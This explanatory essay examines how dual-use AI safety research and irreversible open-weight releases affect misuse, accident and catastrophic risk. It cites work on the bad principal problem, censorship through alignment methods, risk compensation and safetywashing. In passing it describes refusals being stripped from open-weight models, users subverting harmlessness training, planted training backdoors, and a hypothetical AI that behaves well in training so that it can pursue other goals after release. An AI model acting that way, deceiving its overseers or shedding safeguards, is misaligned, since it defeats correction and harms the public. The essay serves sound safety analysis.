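# Irreversible releases of dual-use AI research: how they affect misuse, accidents and catastrophic risk

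## What is the argument, and what does it claim?

Dual-use AI research produces results that can be used both to protect people and to harm them. Much AI safety research is dual-use, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Whether this research lowers the overall danger from AI depends partly on how its results leave the lab and whether anyone can take them back.

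If a company runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access over the internet, and discovers that the model gives real help with dangerous work, such as designing a toxin, it can switch that function off for every customer. If it had instead put the model online for anyone to download, it could post a corrected version, but the copies already on other people's machines would go on working as before. Microsoft was able to take down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after online trolls got it to post abusive tweets (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023, *Safeguarding the safeguards*). If Tay had been a downloadable file, Microsoft could not have withdrawn the copies people already had.

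### The basic terms

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a provider's computers, and users access it as a service. To release a model, its weights, its code or a research finding is to make it available outside the group that produced it. A release is reversible if whoever made it can stop or correct future use of what was released. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

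Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Guest and colleagues use the word to mean alignment with the developer, since companies that offer chatbots to the public generally limit what the chatbot will do for a customer. Developers and users usually want the same thing, because a developer wants satisfied customers, but when a customer wants something harmful, a system that follows its developer refuses. Alignment doesn't require anyone's intentions to be good, so a model that faithfully serves a dictator is well aligned with the dictator. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, call those methods "purpose-agnostic tools".

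Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of people's control over their own future. The scale matters because irreversible harm can also be minor. For example, few people would give up much to prevent the release of a downloadable model that writes slightly better spam, even though it would do some harm and nobody could withdraw it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

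In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments including those of China, the United States and the United Kingdom acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". Most writing on the subject divides the field along the same line. An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended, including harm from a system that pursues goals its developers did not mean it to have. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately brings about with the help of an AI system. (Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" and "malicious use" for roughly the same pair.)

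Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division considers only the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. They added structural risk, which is harm from the way AI changes people's incentives and circumstances. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables helped bring on the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. In the AI example, AI that improves the tracking of submarines and missiles makes a state fear that it could no longer retaliate after a nuclear attack, which pushes it to escalate first in a crisis.

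These categories fit causes better than events, because one event can have several kinds of cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. So the death was an accident with a structural cause. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse, while another, Rohin Shah,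 thinks "accident" already allows for blame, as with the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The distinction between accidents and misuse is still the most important one for decisions about release, because a single piece of research can raise one risk and lower the other. The total risk also includes structural risk, because a release changes how hard competitors race and who ends up holding power.

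### Two meanings of "dual-use"

A technology is usually called dual-use if people can use it, as it stands, for good or ill. Nuclear technology is the standard example, since it yields both electricity and bombs. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes another sense, which it explains with the "tech tree" of a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks later ones. In this sense, a result is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good discoveries, such as a way to build very capable AI that does what people want, and bad ones, such as a way to build equally capable AI that does not.

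Whether a technology counts as good or bad in this game depends on the other players. Steiner calls a technology good if unlocking it for free would improve the chances of a good ending, given the state of the game and what everyone else is likely to do next. The same finding could therefore be helpful in one year and harmful in another. (Steiner also notes a looser habit among AI researchers of calling anything dual-use that advances both alignment and raw capability.)

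The two meanings lead to different worries about release. One is the danger of people using a model as it stands, which they can no longer do through a hosted service once it closes. The other is the danger of what researchers elsewhere might build on a published finding. Closing the service does little about that, because they already know the finding and have copies of it. A laboratory can therefore make an irreversible release by publishing a paper, even if it keeps its weights private.

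Steiner argues that a single paper can be a meaningful share of its sub-field. He counted about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning (keeping a system reliable under unusual inputs) at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, so one good paper amounts to about a fiftieth of that year's sub-field. If only work relevant to very advanced AI counts, he guesses that the effective number is about ten. Even without that guess, the count of 50 is enough reason to check the claim "it would have happened anyway" case by case.

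### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Some research lowers the risk of accidents by making AI systems easier to control.
2. The same controllability also serves people with harmful aims.
3. Nobody can undo certain releases, above all the publication of weights and of methods.
4. After such a release, its makers cannot stop the misuse it adds by withdrawing it.
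5. So the same research can lower total catastrophic risk under one form of release and raise it under another.

The first four are claims about facts, and each could turn out false.

The claim that research on control reduces accidents would fail if the research only made systems look controllable. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluators think it was grasping. If most alignment work produced results like this, step 1 would be wrong, and people would also be less careful than before.

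Step 2 is the most disputed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) shows that it can't be established just by defining a fully aligned system as one that does whatever its operators want, including harm, because a system could be aligned with the goals of a different group. A system aligned with one company may disregard the interests of everyone outside it. But if the group includes every being with a moral claim, there are no outsiders whose interests an aligned system could ignore. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree of it might prevent an AI takeover without making the system a dependable weapon. Whether research on control helps wrongdoers is therefore an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each technique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques plausibly do, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative".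 Step 2 would be false if none of the techniques from research that prevents accidents helped a malicious operator.

The conflict described in step 2 also depends on who holds the weights. Guest and colleagues point out that when the developer does not want misuse and the would-be wrongdoer is a customer, better alignment with the developer lowers both accident risk and misuse risk. The conflict arises when the system obeys the wrongdoer. Publishing the weights can create this conflict because it lets anyone with modest means make a copy that obeys them.

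The irreversibility in step 3 is close to a plain technical fact, since it would be false only if someone could reach every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only two options, accepts it without reservation. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can remove a model from their sites, which is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers but does not affect copies people have already stored.

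Step 4 is only about withdrawal, so it still holds if police, vaccines and better computer security limit the harm from a released model. It would have nothing to apply to if the release added no misuse because people could already do the same things with other models and tools. The added risk is usually called marginal risk, and much depends in practice on estimates of it.

A piece of research may remove some accident risk, *a*, and add some misuse risk, *m*. Leaving structural effects aside, total risk falls if *a* is larger than *m* and rises if *m* is larger. The conclusion is that the form of release can determine which is larger. Because this is a claim about what can happen, it needs only one realistic case of each kind, which makes it fairly easy to defend but not very informative about any particular model. It would be false if *m* stayed below *a* in every realistic open release,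 or if hosts noticed misuse or acted on it so rarely that their power to withdraw access made no difference.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the developer hosting a model, and the government above it, mean well. Otherwise, the developer's ability to change the model does not protect the public. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In that setting, the power to change a model after release is itself a tool for misuse, and a downloaded copy that the developer cannot change may be worth having.

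### Where values come in

Two people could agree on every fact in the five steps and still disagree about a release, because the decision also depends on value judgements. One is what to count as misuse. Societies disagree about where free speech ends, for example, so Ball and Hackemann use a strict test: a use is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it. Adding accidents and misuse into one total requires another judgement, about how to compare harms such as a large number of deaths and a lasting dictatorship. A third is how much risk to accept for the sake of the benefits. Bengio and colleagues observe that open weights let poorer communities adapt models to their own languages and let outside researchers find flaws. For models too weak to be dangerous, they say, these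 gains may outweigh the added risk, depending on the decision-makers' risk tolerance.

The five steps do not imply that safety research should stop, and most of those who raise the dual-use worry most forcefully reject that conclusion. Ball and Hackemann reject it because badly aligned chatbots have already featured in reported suicides, and because the stakes grow as AI systems act with less supervision. Guest and colleagues call alignment efforts "extremely valuable" and expect that institutions can control the side effects. Steiner rejects both doing nothing and never holding a project back on dual-use grounds.

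The argument applies to releases where the added misuse could be catastrophic, and even there it is one consideration among several. It does not imply that all openness is harmful. If a release adds little misuse, being unable to withdraw it does little harm, and the benefits of openness can easily outweigh that harm. How much weight the argument deserves depends first on step 2, and therefore on what alignment techniques do for someone with bad intentions.

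## How can research that prevents accidents make misuse easier?

An AI system that follows instructions only some of the time is a poor tool for any long plan, harmful or harmless. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, all of which must go right, and the system does each step as its operator intends 90 per cent of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently and nobody repairs the failures, the plan works about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005). If safety research raises the figure for each step to 99 per cent, the plan works about 60 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real operator would repair some of the failures, but they show why control matters so much more for a long campaign than for a single dangerous request, where the same improvement only raises the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent.

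Some AI systems fail because they lack the skill to do a task, and alignment research does little about that. People who study accidents worry about a different kind of failure, in which a system could do the task but pursues something else. Fixing this makes the system more useful to anyone who controls it, including people who want to misuse it.

Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. An AI system's principal is the person or organisation with which it is aligned. If the principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment does harm by making the system more helpful to the principal and less risky for the principal to use. For example, fear of a catastrophic malfunction may otherwise deter a totalitarian government from using AI for mass surveillance.

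A customer of a hosted chatbot is normally not its principal. The problem therefore concerns developers, governments that can command developers, and anyone who gets hold of the weights. How much a technique would help them depends on what it does and what access it requires.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This makes the method simpler and more efficient for anyone who uses it, including people who intend harm.

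Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, a helpful and honest model follows the user's instructions and tells the truth, while a harmless model withholds dangerous output even if the user wants it and it is true. Harmlessness is therefore a separate aim that can conflict with the other two, and a developer can train for helpfulness alone.

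OpenAI did this for a time with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. Nathan Labenz describes the helpful version in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023). He got access as an early customer in August 2022 and then joined OpenAI's red team, a group of about 30 people who looked for dangerous behaviour before the launch. He says he spent two months on the model, working 80 hours a week, and that it tried to satisfy every request, however vile. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons.

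Late in the project OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and this version failed to refuse as well. However, the Financial Times (2023) reported in April that testers had found the answers considerably safer as testing went on, and that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says these measures prevent certain kinds of misuse but are limited and "remain brittle in some cases". Labenz's later experience fits that description. He thought the controls on ChatGPT, which OpenAI first launched with a weaker model, were far more effective than those he had seen as a tester. But successive versions of GPT-4 still complied with one of his old test requests, for help with a targeted email scam.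 A version in late 2023 refused it but complied with a subtler wording.

Guest and colleagues point out that the early model was in one sense more aligned than the released one, because it did what its users asked more faithfully, and that this made it more dangerous. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release it. The case is good evidence that a model can be helpful without being harmless. It is weaker evidence that training for helpfulness adds to misuse, because Labenz describes no comparison with the same model before that training. He is also the only source for the assassination episode, though the other testers support his broader account of a model that became safer in stages.

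To retrain a model in this way, a person needs either its weights or a hosted service that lets customers train their own version. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing power and expertise required as moderate to high, which is far less than it takes to build a model from scratch. A developer with bad intentions already has this access. It can choose raters who share its ideology, brief them carefully, and collect only the comparisons that favour its view.

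### Written principles, internal steering and correction

Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, replaces most of the human raters with a language model. The developer writes a set of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. In the later stage of training, a model's judgements of which answers fit the principles better replace human preferences. Anthropic introduced the method to make models harmless. *Constitutional AI* (2022) argues that each step from simple prompting to RLHF to the new method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and that the methods therefore "make it easier to train pernicious systems". It adds that the first stage, where the model learns from its revised answers, might be especially accessible because it doesn't require reinforcement learning, which is more demanding.

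A person with harmful aims gains two further things from it. One is speed, since Ball and Hackemann note that a provider can edit written guidelines with less effort than it takes to gather new preferences and retrain a reward model. The other is privacy. A developer who relies on human raters has to find people willing to reward the behaviour it wants, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist, whereas a model that does the rating will not. *Constitutional AI* raises a related worry on the accident side: with fewer people involved, developers may deploy systems that humans have not thoroughly tested and observed. So the method can add to accidents as well as reduce them. (It also spares people the unpleasant work of coaxing harmful text out of models all day, which its authors count in its favour.)

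Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity as it produces an answer, without changing its training. Researchers train a separate classifier to recognise the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, and can then strengthen the trait by adding that activity. This offers a way to prevent accidents by making a system more honest, or less inclined to seek power, without relying on the system's descriptions of itself. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that the same intervention can make a model less honest or more power-seeking. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which normally only the developer has for a hosted model but everyone has for an open-weight model. People have already turned similar work against its purpose by using interpretability research on how models represent refusal to remove refusals from open-weight models.

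Corrigibility is more an aim than a technique. A corrigible system lets people correct it, including by changing its goals, so that they can fix a design mistake before it causes damage. This may be the clearest case of accident prevention making misuse easier, because the same property prevents the accident and permits the misuse. Someone with bad intentions could give the system harmful goals if they gained whatever position it recognises as entitled to correct it.

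The table lists these techniques alongside two others that Ball and Hackemann analyse: training-data filtering and the controls that providers place around a running model.

| Technique | What it does | What it offers someone with harmful aims | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model towards answers that raters prefer | A model that follows instructions closely, with or without refusals | The weights, or a service that lets customers retrain the model |
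| Constitutional AI | Trains a model on a model's judgements against written principles | New aims by editing a text, with few raters to recruit | The weights and the means to train |
| Internal steering | Strengthens or weakens a trait while the model runs | A model that is less honest, or more inclined to seek power | The model's internal activity |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction | A system that takes on whatever goals its controller gives it | A position of authority over the system |
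| Filtering of training data | Keeps unwanted material out of the model's knowledge | A model that never learned of an event or an idea | The developer's whole training process, with very high computing costs |
| Hidden instructions and output filters | Shape or block answers as people use the model | Fast, cheap, shallow control over answers | Control of the running service |

Open weights make the methods in the first four rows available to many more people. Nearly everyone is still unable to filter a model's training data, because that requires training a new model from scratch.

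### Does alignment have to make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether the conflict is inherent in alignment itself or comes only from the methods people use. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people can.

Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable misaligned AGI would have a reason to acquire them, and one strong enough to overpower humanity might do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this argument, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, as credible but don't claim that anyone has proved it. Critics reply that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power for most goals, and that pursuing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the downsides would be small for a vastly superior system, and that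 extreme power does help with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", though perhaps not with a limited one such as "have fun tonight". They concede that a misaligned system might pose less danger of a takeover if its goals are limited, or if it runs on habits of response and doesn't plan.

If AGI is aligned, the risk of a takeover comes from the people who control it rather than from the AGI itself. It would serve those people and give them more power than any technology has yet given anyone. A small group in control could use it to rule everyone else, and if access is wide, any one person with access could try to do the same.

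The second half of the dilemma isn't true by definition, because a system could be aligned with everyone who has a moral claim, and because alignment comes in degrees. But the paper doesn't treat partial alignment as a safe middle course. A very powerful system might need only one act to cause a catastrophe, and partial alignment might make it obedient enough to carry out that act without making it any less likely to seize power.

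Their last reason concerns whether a system stays aligned over time. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match as the group changes its mind. A general planning a coup over several months, for example, would revise the plan as events unfold. A statically aligned system would share his aims at first but might stop cooperating once they changed, so he could not depend on it. A dynamically aligned system would follow him through every revision. Static alignment therefore gives some protection against elaborate misuse, but only because the system can drift out of agreement with the people in charge, which is how an accident begins. Dynamic alignment best prevents accidents of this sort, but it also makes the system most useful to the general.

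The conflict is therefore not logically necessary, but the paper still predicts it in practice because alignment techniques are general and reusable. Someone could align a system with the interests of all humanity, and someone else with the right access could later use the same methods to align it with himself. The broad original target would then protect nobody. He could also leave the first system alone and use the published methods to align a second one with himself.

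They trace two routes. Users can manipulate a system that someone else has aligned, and training for helpfulness and honesty makes what they extract more accurate and useful. Designers can simply apply the techniques as they please, and a thief who steals the weights, or a government that coerces the staff, is in much the same position as a designer. The route through designers looks the stronger of the two to me as an argument, because—

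unlike the route through users—it needs no flaw in anybody's safeguards. It needs only a designer with bad aims, or one who takes orders from somebody with bad aims.

Most of the evidence on misuse by users concerns current models, while the claim about catastrophe concerns future ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies in which people with a language model and internet access produced plans for a biological attack that were not significantly more viable than those of people with internet access alone. They also cite 2025 tests by Anthropic and OpenAI that suggest models can give real help. For AGI, they argue from the definition that since groups of very capable people can make biological weapons, a system that outdoes such people could too. This is a sound argument about capability, but it doesn't show that anyone could steer such a system. A future system might hold its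 goals so firmly that nobody could retrain it cheaply, or its makers might have built it to obey even more readily than today's assistants do.

### The record on censorship

The best-documented misuse of alignment methods by those who control them is political. Ball and Hackemann collected cases from each stage of model production, mostly from China, where rules from August 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values".

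Chinese companies first filter objectionable material out of the training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. The regulator then reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, in addition to prompts the model must refuse. Once a model is running, filters can replace what it has already written. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. As a result of these controls, chatbots such as DeepSeek's and Baidu's decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and amplify the Party's position on Taiwan.

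State control has shaped so much of the available text in Simplified Chinese that Western models also give somewhat censored answers to prompts in that language, even though their makers never intended it.

Private owners can do the same thing. Ball and Hackemann describe how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, changed its tone and promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa after Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked. The shifts apparently came from changes to the hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation. Some of those changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led the chatbot to praise Hitler. More precise control might have avoided such side effects. This fits the bad principal problem, since an owner with an agenda benefits from research that makes steering more precise.

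It is harder to say how much alignment research has contributed to this censorship. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that a government determined to censor has other means, such as banning foreign models, which China has done. Keyword lists are also much older than language models. The newer methods seem to let a government offer the public a capable chatbot and still control what it tells them, whereas a ban leaves people with no chatbot. The cases show that principals do redirect these methods on a large scale, but they provide no evidence about mass death. They also don't support keeping weights private, because the culprits are states and the companies that host the models.

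### Safety work that does not help wrongdoers

Harmlessness training is the obvious counterexample to the claim that alignment helps wrongdoers, because it comes from the same research, uses the same techniques, and exists to stop misuse. Leaving aside its effect on how readily developers release their systems, it clearly works to some extent, as the difference between the early and released versions of GPT-4 shows. But it restrains users, not principals. Users can sometimes get around it by exploiting the tension between the instructions to be helpful and to be harmless, and people who hold a model's weights have removed it cheaply.

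Robert West and Roland Aydin—

in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in a computing magazine—go further and argue that harmlessness training may undermine itself. To teach a model what is good, a developer also has to teach it what is bad. The better the model separates the two, the easier it may be for someone to reverse its behaviour along that one line and leave its other abilities intact. They describe three versions, which differ in the access they require. A person who can reach the model's internals could make the reversal there. A person who can only send it messages could press it into a bad role. Someone could also let the model answer normally and have a second model rewrite the answers to fit other values, as an autocratic state might do if it lacked the means to train a chatbot of its own.

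The last version is the most difficult for developers because the rewriting happens where their safeguards cannot reach. But the paradox is unproven as a general law. West and Aydin say that better alignment "may" make subversion easier, and they cite one line of research with theoretical and experimental support for the version that works through messages. The testers found it harder to get GPT-4 to answer ordinary requests as training went on, which is evidence against the paradox, at least for such requests. A model with no harmlessness training also needs no subverting, so the training would leave the world worse off only if the reversed model were more useful to a wrongdoer than a model that never had it. The column does not show that. If the paradox holds in a weaker form, harmlessness training protects less than it appears to.

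Research on making models robust to unusual and hostile inputs looks more promising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe, because it stabilises whatever goals a system already has and doesn't supply new ones. Complete success would also stop users from persuading a model to drop its safeguards. But they caution that a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be very hard to redirect, so robustness could make an accident worse. The record on censorship also implies that robustness counters misuse by outsiders much better than misuse by the people who control a model. When those people are the wrongdoers, the hostile inputs come from citizens trying to get a straight answer, and robustness blocks them too. Ball and Hackemann report the view that ways around a model's safeguards can serve as insurance for freedom, as virtual private networks do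 for people behind a national firewall.

A system might also resist misuse itself. If an AGI had a firm goal of not serving harmful ends, its superior abilities should let it defeat most attempts to misuse it, including some by its own designers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this possibility seriously but doubt that it would give full protection. Training might instil the goal incompletely, or a designer might have planted a hidden weakness during training. Customers may not want an assistant that overrules them. The current shift from chatbots to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, also creates more points of attack. The most important problem is that a system that won't let bad people change its goals may not let good people change them either, so resistance to misuse competes directly with corrigibility, or openness to correction. Developers therefore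 have to weigh the risk of being unable to correct their own mistakes against the risk that whoever controls the system later will misuse it.

Other safety work does little to steer systems, and it provides the strongest case against a general tradeoff between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. Guest and colleagues list several lines of research that may reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they add to usefulness. These include anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system behaves in a novel way, and deliberately creating small, contained examples of misalignment to study. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add AI control, which looks for ways to keep a system safe even if it is working against its operators. A warning that a system is behaving oddly is of some use to a dictator, but it does not make the system do what he wants. Such work can't replace alignment,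 because people also need systems that do as they intend. It can also be hard to identify, and Guest and colleagues' reviewers sometimes disagreed about which projects belonged on the list.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of how its technique might help malicious people. But according to Ball and Hackemann, an analysis of similar impact statements at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, found that most authors considered their work's impact superficially and dwelt on its benefits.

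## Can safer systems cause more harm because more of them are released?

A developer that considers its system too dangerous to release will keep it in the laboratory, where it can hurt few people. If safety research makes the system somewhat less dangerous, the developer may release it, exposing the public to a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Safety research can therefore make each system safer and still lead to more accidents. Unlike the bad principal problem, this can happen when everyone involved means well.

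Guest and colleagues distinguish three such effects. Developers may release systems that are safe enough for them but not for everyone else, people may think systems are safer than they are, and safety work may speed up the development of more capable systems. These problems need different remedies. Better information would correct a mistaken belief about safety, but it would not stop a developer that knows the risk and accepts it because other people bear most of it.

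### The dangerous valley

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system brings a benefit of 10, and that an accident would cause a loss of 50 to the developer and 1,000 to society as a whole. The developer gains on average, and so releases the system, if the probability of an accident is below 20 per cent (10/50), but society gains on average only if the probability is below 1 per cent (10/1,000).

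| Probability of an accident | Developer's expected result from release | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | Yes | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| 0.5% | 10 − 0.25 = 9.75 | Yes | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Research that cuts the probability of harm from 30 to 10 per cent makes the system two-thirds less dangerous, but society's expected loss rises from zero to 90 because the system is now released. If the research cuts the probability to 0.5 per cent, society has an expected gain of 5.

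Guest and colleagues call this intermediate range of safety the "dangerous valley". It exists because most of the harm from an accident falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the developer bore the full 1,000, it would also stop at 1 per cent, and there would be no valley.

The research does harm in this example only because it brings the risk below the developer's own threshold for release. A system with a 15 per cent chance of an accident would already be on the market, at an expected loss to society of 140, and cutting the chance to 10 per cent would reduce the loss to 90. So partial progress on safety is dangerous when developers are holding a system back because of the risk, but helpful when they have released it or are about to.

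Safety work can also increase the risk of harm before release. A sufficiently capable model might be dangerous while its developer is still training it, and safety work could persuade the developer to start or continue training. Regulators and the public can make a similar mistake if they drop their objections to a system once it seems moderately safe.

### Competition and risk compensation

In the example above, the developer can only release the system or hold it back. Real developers also choose how powerful a system to build, and they may use a gain in safety to build a more powerful one. Taking more risks because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. Drivers with seat belts are a familiar example, though the extra risks usually cancel only part of the safety benefit.

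Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this effect among competing AI developers in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into an interactive tool, explains how it works in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a developer can reach. A developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and expect a larger reward if no disaster happens.

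A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, so the risk would fall if developers kept performance the same. But each developer can now aim for higher performance, and has a reason to do so because its rivals can too. This competition can leave the systems on the market as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

The outcome is different if developers are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance would be prohibitively expensive. They can't use the breakthrough to build something more powerful, so it always reduces the risk. This leads to the odd conclusion that safety research may be most useful among developers who care little about safety, since they are the ones likely to be at the boundary. If developers are fairly careful, small improvements might encourage them to be less so, and only the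 largest improvements are sure to help. (The model ignores the possibility that safety research moves the boundary itself, which would allow some risk compensation even there.)

In this model, total risk rises above its starting point only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model is therefore better support for the claim that competition can waste safety research than for the claim that it backfires.

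*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, presents a related model in which total risk rises more easily. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version available is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it least. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

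In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3), and one state is at level 2 while the other is at level 1. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle into waiting, and they deploy only a weaker, safer version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, waiting is no longer stable, and both deploy the most powerful version they have. Under the draft's rules and settings, the race as a whole has about a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster when each such deployment carries a 21 per cent risk. When research cuts that risk by about a quarter, to 16 per cent, the race's chance of ending in disaster rises more than fourfold, to about 17 per cent.

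Once systems are safe enough that the states are already deploying everything they can, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk. States reach that point at a lower level of safety when enmity is high, because bitter rivals take large risks anyway. This matches the result about the performance boundary.

Much of the jump's size comes from the model's simplicity. A state has only a few versions to choose from, so its behaviour changes abruptly, and both sides know the exact odds of a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the rivals settle on the least dangerous of the stable outcomes. Rivals who failed to coordinate might already be deploying the technology, in which case making it safer would lower the risk of a disaster.

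Later work gives some support to the basic mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster as they advance. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If real developers also respond more to their position in the race than to the level of risk, a safety breakthrough would lead them to take less extra risk than the models predict.

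### False security

The models assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are, but Guest and colleagues also worry that safety work could lead people to underestimate the danger. The most alarming possibility is a system that behaves well during training so that it will be released and can then pursue other goals. In 2023 they thought existing systems were not capable of such sophisticated deception.

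A method can also work well on current systems and fail on more capable ones. If it makes accidents rare now, governments may see no need to prepare for accidents with later systems. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned when the company released it. Microsoft could apparently have improved it with human feedback. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that the company didn't, because the chatbot made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. This is speculative, since nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a better-behaved Bing. The argument also holds only as long as the failures that people notice do little harm.

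Some developers may deliberately encourage a false sense of security through safetywashing, which is work that looks like safety research but does little to reduce risk. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They examined whether a developer could score better on safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

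They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of test results along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Finally, they checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety benchmark as on the capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means exactly the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

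| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a stand-in for human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
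| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own views back | −66.8% |

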